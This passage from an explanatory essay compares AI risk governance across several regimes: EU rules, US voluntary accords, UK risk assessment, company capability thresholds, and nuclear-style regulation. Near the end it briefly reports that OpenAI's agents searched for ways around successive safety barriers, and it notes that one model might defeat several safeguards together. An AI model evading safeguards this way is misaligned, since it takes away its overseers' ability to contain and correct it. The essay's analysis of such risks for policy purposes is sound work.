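The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from very high capability and could spread widely through the products built on a model. The Act presumes that a model has such capability if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Developers of these models must test them, protect them from theft, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

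The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply, comes closer than the other rules to requiring a forecast. Signatories must always examine four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, they estimate the probability and severity of harm and compare the result with criteria they set themselves for acceptable risk. The estimate can be a probability distribution, a position on a risk matrix or a description in words. It concerns a specific model and danger, so it is closer to the step-by-step risk models described earlier than to a p(doom).

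The new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm caused by a defective product, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Claimants do not have to prove negligence, and liability does not depend on a forecast or a list of uses. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, which matters for chatbots, but not discrimination by itself.

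An ordinary user could find it almost impossible to prove that an AI model is defective, so courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, as long as the claimant shows that this is likely. A maker can generally still escape liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence could be important for a developer whose model behaves in a way nobody has seen before.

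A company can pay damages only up to what it is worth. This limit weakens lawsuits like those against Character.AI, and it also weakens a company's incentive to prevent very large harms. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million. If humanity went extinct, no one would be left to sue or to hear the case. The directive is therefore well suited to cases where a chatbot injures one user, but it provides hardly any protection against the disasters that p(doom) estimates cover.

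### Governments acting without a general law

The United States has no mandatory national framework for AI companies. A voluntary system can give the federal government up to 30 days of early access to new models, according to *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026). The rules for selecting these models are based on what the models can do, but the rules are not public. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the government does not plan to publish the framework. A presidential order from June 2026 lets officials classify the tests that identify a "covered frontier model" and gives the decision to the director of the National Security Agency. Secrecy can protect information about weapons or hacking, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a threshold makes sense.

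The government has also acted against specific products. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline, as Scribner reports, and later let Mythos return in a limited form with added safeguards. The government can intervene like this without a general theory of AI risk, but unless it publishes a standard, other developers have little way of knowing what would lead to the same treatment.

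The accord of September 29, 2026 applies to Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) lists its four layers as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and at first had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that deadlines followed in December. By December 31, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

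None of these commitments specifies an acceptable level of risk or a dangerous level of ability. The auditors are due a month before the standards they might check, and their work has no deadline. They could still be useful if they had access to the unpublished figures, such as the number of runs a company monitored. But an auditor who only confirms that a company followed its own standards cannot tell the public whether those standards are strict enough.

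Britain provides an example of a government that does use probabilities to decide which dangers to plan for. Mengesha and colleagues report that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away, and risks with an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The second rule would probably not exclude AI if officials accepted the forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's studies:

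| Forecast of an event by 2030 | Probability | Approximate chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Median LEAP expert, mid-2026: AI kills a tenth of humanity | 0.3% | 1 in 1,500 |
| Median superforecaster, 2022: AI kills a tenth of humanity | 0.01% | 1 in 80,000 |
| Median superforecaster, 2022: AI causes extinction | 0.0001% | 1 in 8 million |

Even the superforecasters of 2022 put the probability of a global catastrophe slightly above the minimum, though their figure for extinction was far below it. The two-year horizon is a greater obstacle, because it can exclude a danger no matter how likely it becomes in the third year. Mengesha and colleagues also object that the British system treats AI as gradually worsening other risks rather than as a possible emergency in itself.

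### From a test result to a release

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds. The details vary, but the usual procedure has six steps:

1. The company chooses a severe harm, such as a biological attack, and works out how a model could contribute to it.
2. It describes the level of ability at which that contribution would become dangerous. This is the capability threshold.
3. It chooses tests for that ability and sets a warning level below the threshold.
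4. If a model reaches the warning level, staff investigate further or treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold.
5. Crossing the threshold requires specified safeguards, such as filters against misuse and stronger protection against theft of the model.
6. Staff assess whether the safeguards are good enough, and senior managers decide whether to release the model.

Mengesha and colleagues describe such "if-then commitments" as tripwires rather than forecasts, because the company decides in advance what it will do without predicting when it will have to. The company still needs a rough estimate of how fast AI is progressing. Suppose the dangerous level is the ability to complete 80-hour software tasks, the company tests every three months, and the length of task that models can complete doubles every three months. The warning level can be no higher than 40 hours, or a model might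 pass the dangerous level between tests. If the safeguards take another two months to build, the warning level has to drop to about 25 hours.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* distinguishes "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from "Critical" capability, which could create new ones. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, a far higher threshold than in California's law. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. One of OpenAI's criteria for including a danger in the framework is that the risk is "net new", which is another form of the marginal-risk test. According to Scribner, OpenAI has since rewritten its safety rules in response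 to the attack on Hugging Face, adding stronger monitoring and security.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The September 2025 version covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research by AI, and models that might undermine human control. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

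Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has led to a clear example of the fourth step. In May 2025 the company had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the relevant threshold for weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. That was a sensible response to an uncertain test, since the burden of unnecessary safeguards was small compared with the harm they might prevent. A February 2026 version of the policy dropped Anthropic's earlier promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready, and gave more weight to published risk reports and safety goals.

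These frameworks do not make a release depend on a probability of extinction. Two managers who put p(doom) at 1% and 30% can apply the same threshold if they agree on which abilities are dangerous and which safeguards work. But the more worried manager would probably want a lower threshold and stricter safeguards, so the two could still disagree when the company writes or revises its rules.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that thresholds differ substantially between developers and that nobody can reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. They warn that commercial pressure tends to defeat voluntary restraint. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their thresholds and follow their own frameworks, but it does not require them to use the same thresholds.

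### Anthropic's delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research is continuing. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

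In a response published in December, the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5–7% of the delay. A delay in one training run doesn't necessarily delay the whole field by the same amount, because other developers keep working and smaller-scale research can make the next run more productive.

The estimate measures lost time, not lower risk, so it does not settle whether the delay was worthwhile. Two or three extra days would make little difference if everyone spent them as before. But if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a weakness that would otherwise have let someone steal the model, risk could fall much more than it would from the extra days alone. To judge the decision, an outsider would need to know which safeguards improved and how much they reduced the risk.

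Rivals' behaviour also affects how long a company can wait. Scribner describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would benefit from slowing down together but a company that slows down alone may fall behind. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call for governments to coordinate a slowdown of risky jumps in capability. Both said they had already paused some of their work over safety concerns and resumed it after adding safeguards.

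### Choosing the threshold from an acceptable risk

A clearly defined capability threshold can still be set at the wrong level. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, for example by limiting how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood of a specified amount of damage from cybercrime. Companies would use that limit to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a model. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled because they concern the harm itself, but think they are too hard to evaluate reliably for companies to base each release decision directly on them.

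Their proposal can be illustrated with invented numbers. A company decides that its model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a certain kind of attack. If *n* people attempt the attack each year, and the model raises each person's chance of success from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the added probability is approximately

n × (p₁ − p₀)

With 200 attempts a year and a 1-in-a-million chance of success without AI, *p*₁ can be at most 1.5 in a million. The capability threshold is therefore the test result at which experts would expect the model to raise the chance of success by 50%. If safeguards deny the model's help to 90% of the people who attempt the attack, the company could accept a model that made success six times as likely for the other 10%.

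The calculation's weak point is the number of attempts, because the company cannot learn from its tests whether 200 or 2,000 is right. At 2,000, a model without safeguards would be allowed to raise the chance of success by only 5%. But outsiders could at least see from the calculation why the threshold is where it is and which estimate to challenge. The calculation also separates the technical question of how much danger the model adds from the political question of how much the public should accept. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ultimately set the acceptable level, because the company that profits from a release should not decide alone what risk others must bear.

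### The comparison with nuclear power

In 1986 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for people living near a plant. Ordinary accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the limit was about 5 in 10 million a year. Nobody can measure such a small risk directly, so the NRC also uses engineering targets. The main one is that serious damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

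Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often a nuclear reactor's core would be damaged. They list events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a loss of electricity, and multiply the frequency of each by the chance that the safety systems then fail. If a plant's owner wants to change its design, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers how much the change would raise the estimated risk. It also requires the plant to keep adequate safety margins and several independent layers of protection, even if a calculation suggests that one layer is unnecessary.

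This is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend for AI. A public goal about deaths leads to a technical target that engineers can work with, and the engineering rules provide protection if the estimates are wrong, which they can be. The world has had five major core meltdowns at nuclear power plants in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, counting the three reactors at Fukushima separately. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, or 2.5 times the NRC's target, although Chernobyl had a design that the NRC would not have licensed. At Fukushima, one tsunami disabled several safety systems that might have looked independent on paper.

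AI developers have much less data and theory to put into such a calculation. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, and engineers understand the physics of an overheating reactor well. Nobody has comparable data on how often a model's safeguards fail against a determined attacker, or a theory that predicts what a more capable model will do. A model's behaviour can also change much more from year to year than a reactor's, because developers can retrain the model or give it new tools.

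Unlike a broken valve, OpenAI's agents looked for a way around the next barrier. Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards could therefore make an AI system look much safer than it is, because the same model might defeat all of them.

An American company needs a licence before it can run a nuclear reactor, and the regulator can refuse it. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act require a developer to publish its assessment of catastrophic risk, but they give no official the power to approve a model before its release. A government could adopt some nuclear practices without waiting for better risk estimates, such as requiring a second safeguard that does not depend on the first, or making a developer show that it can still shut a system down after its monitoring has failed.
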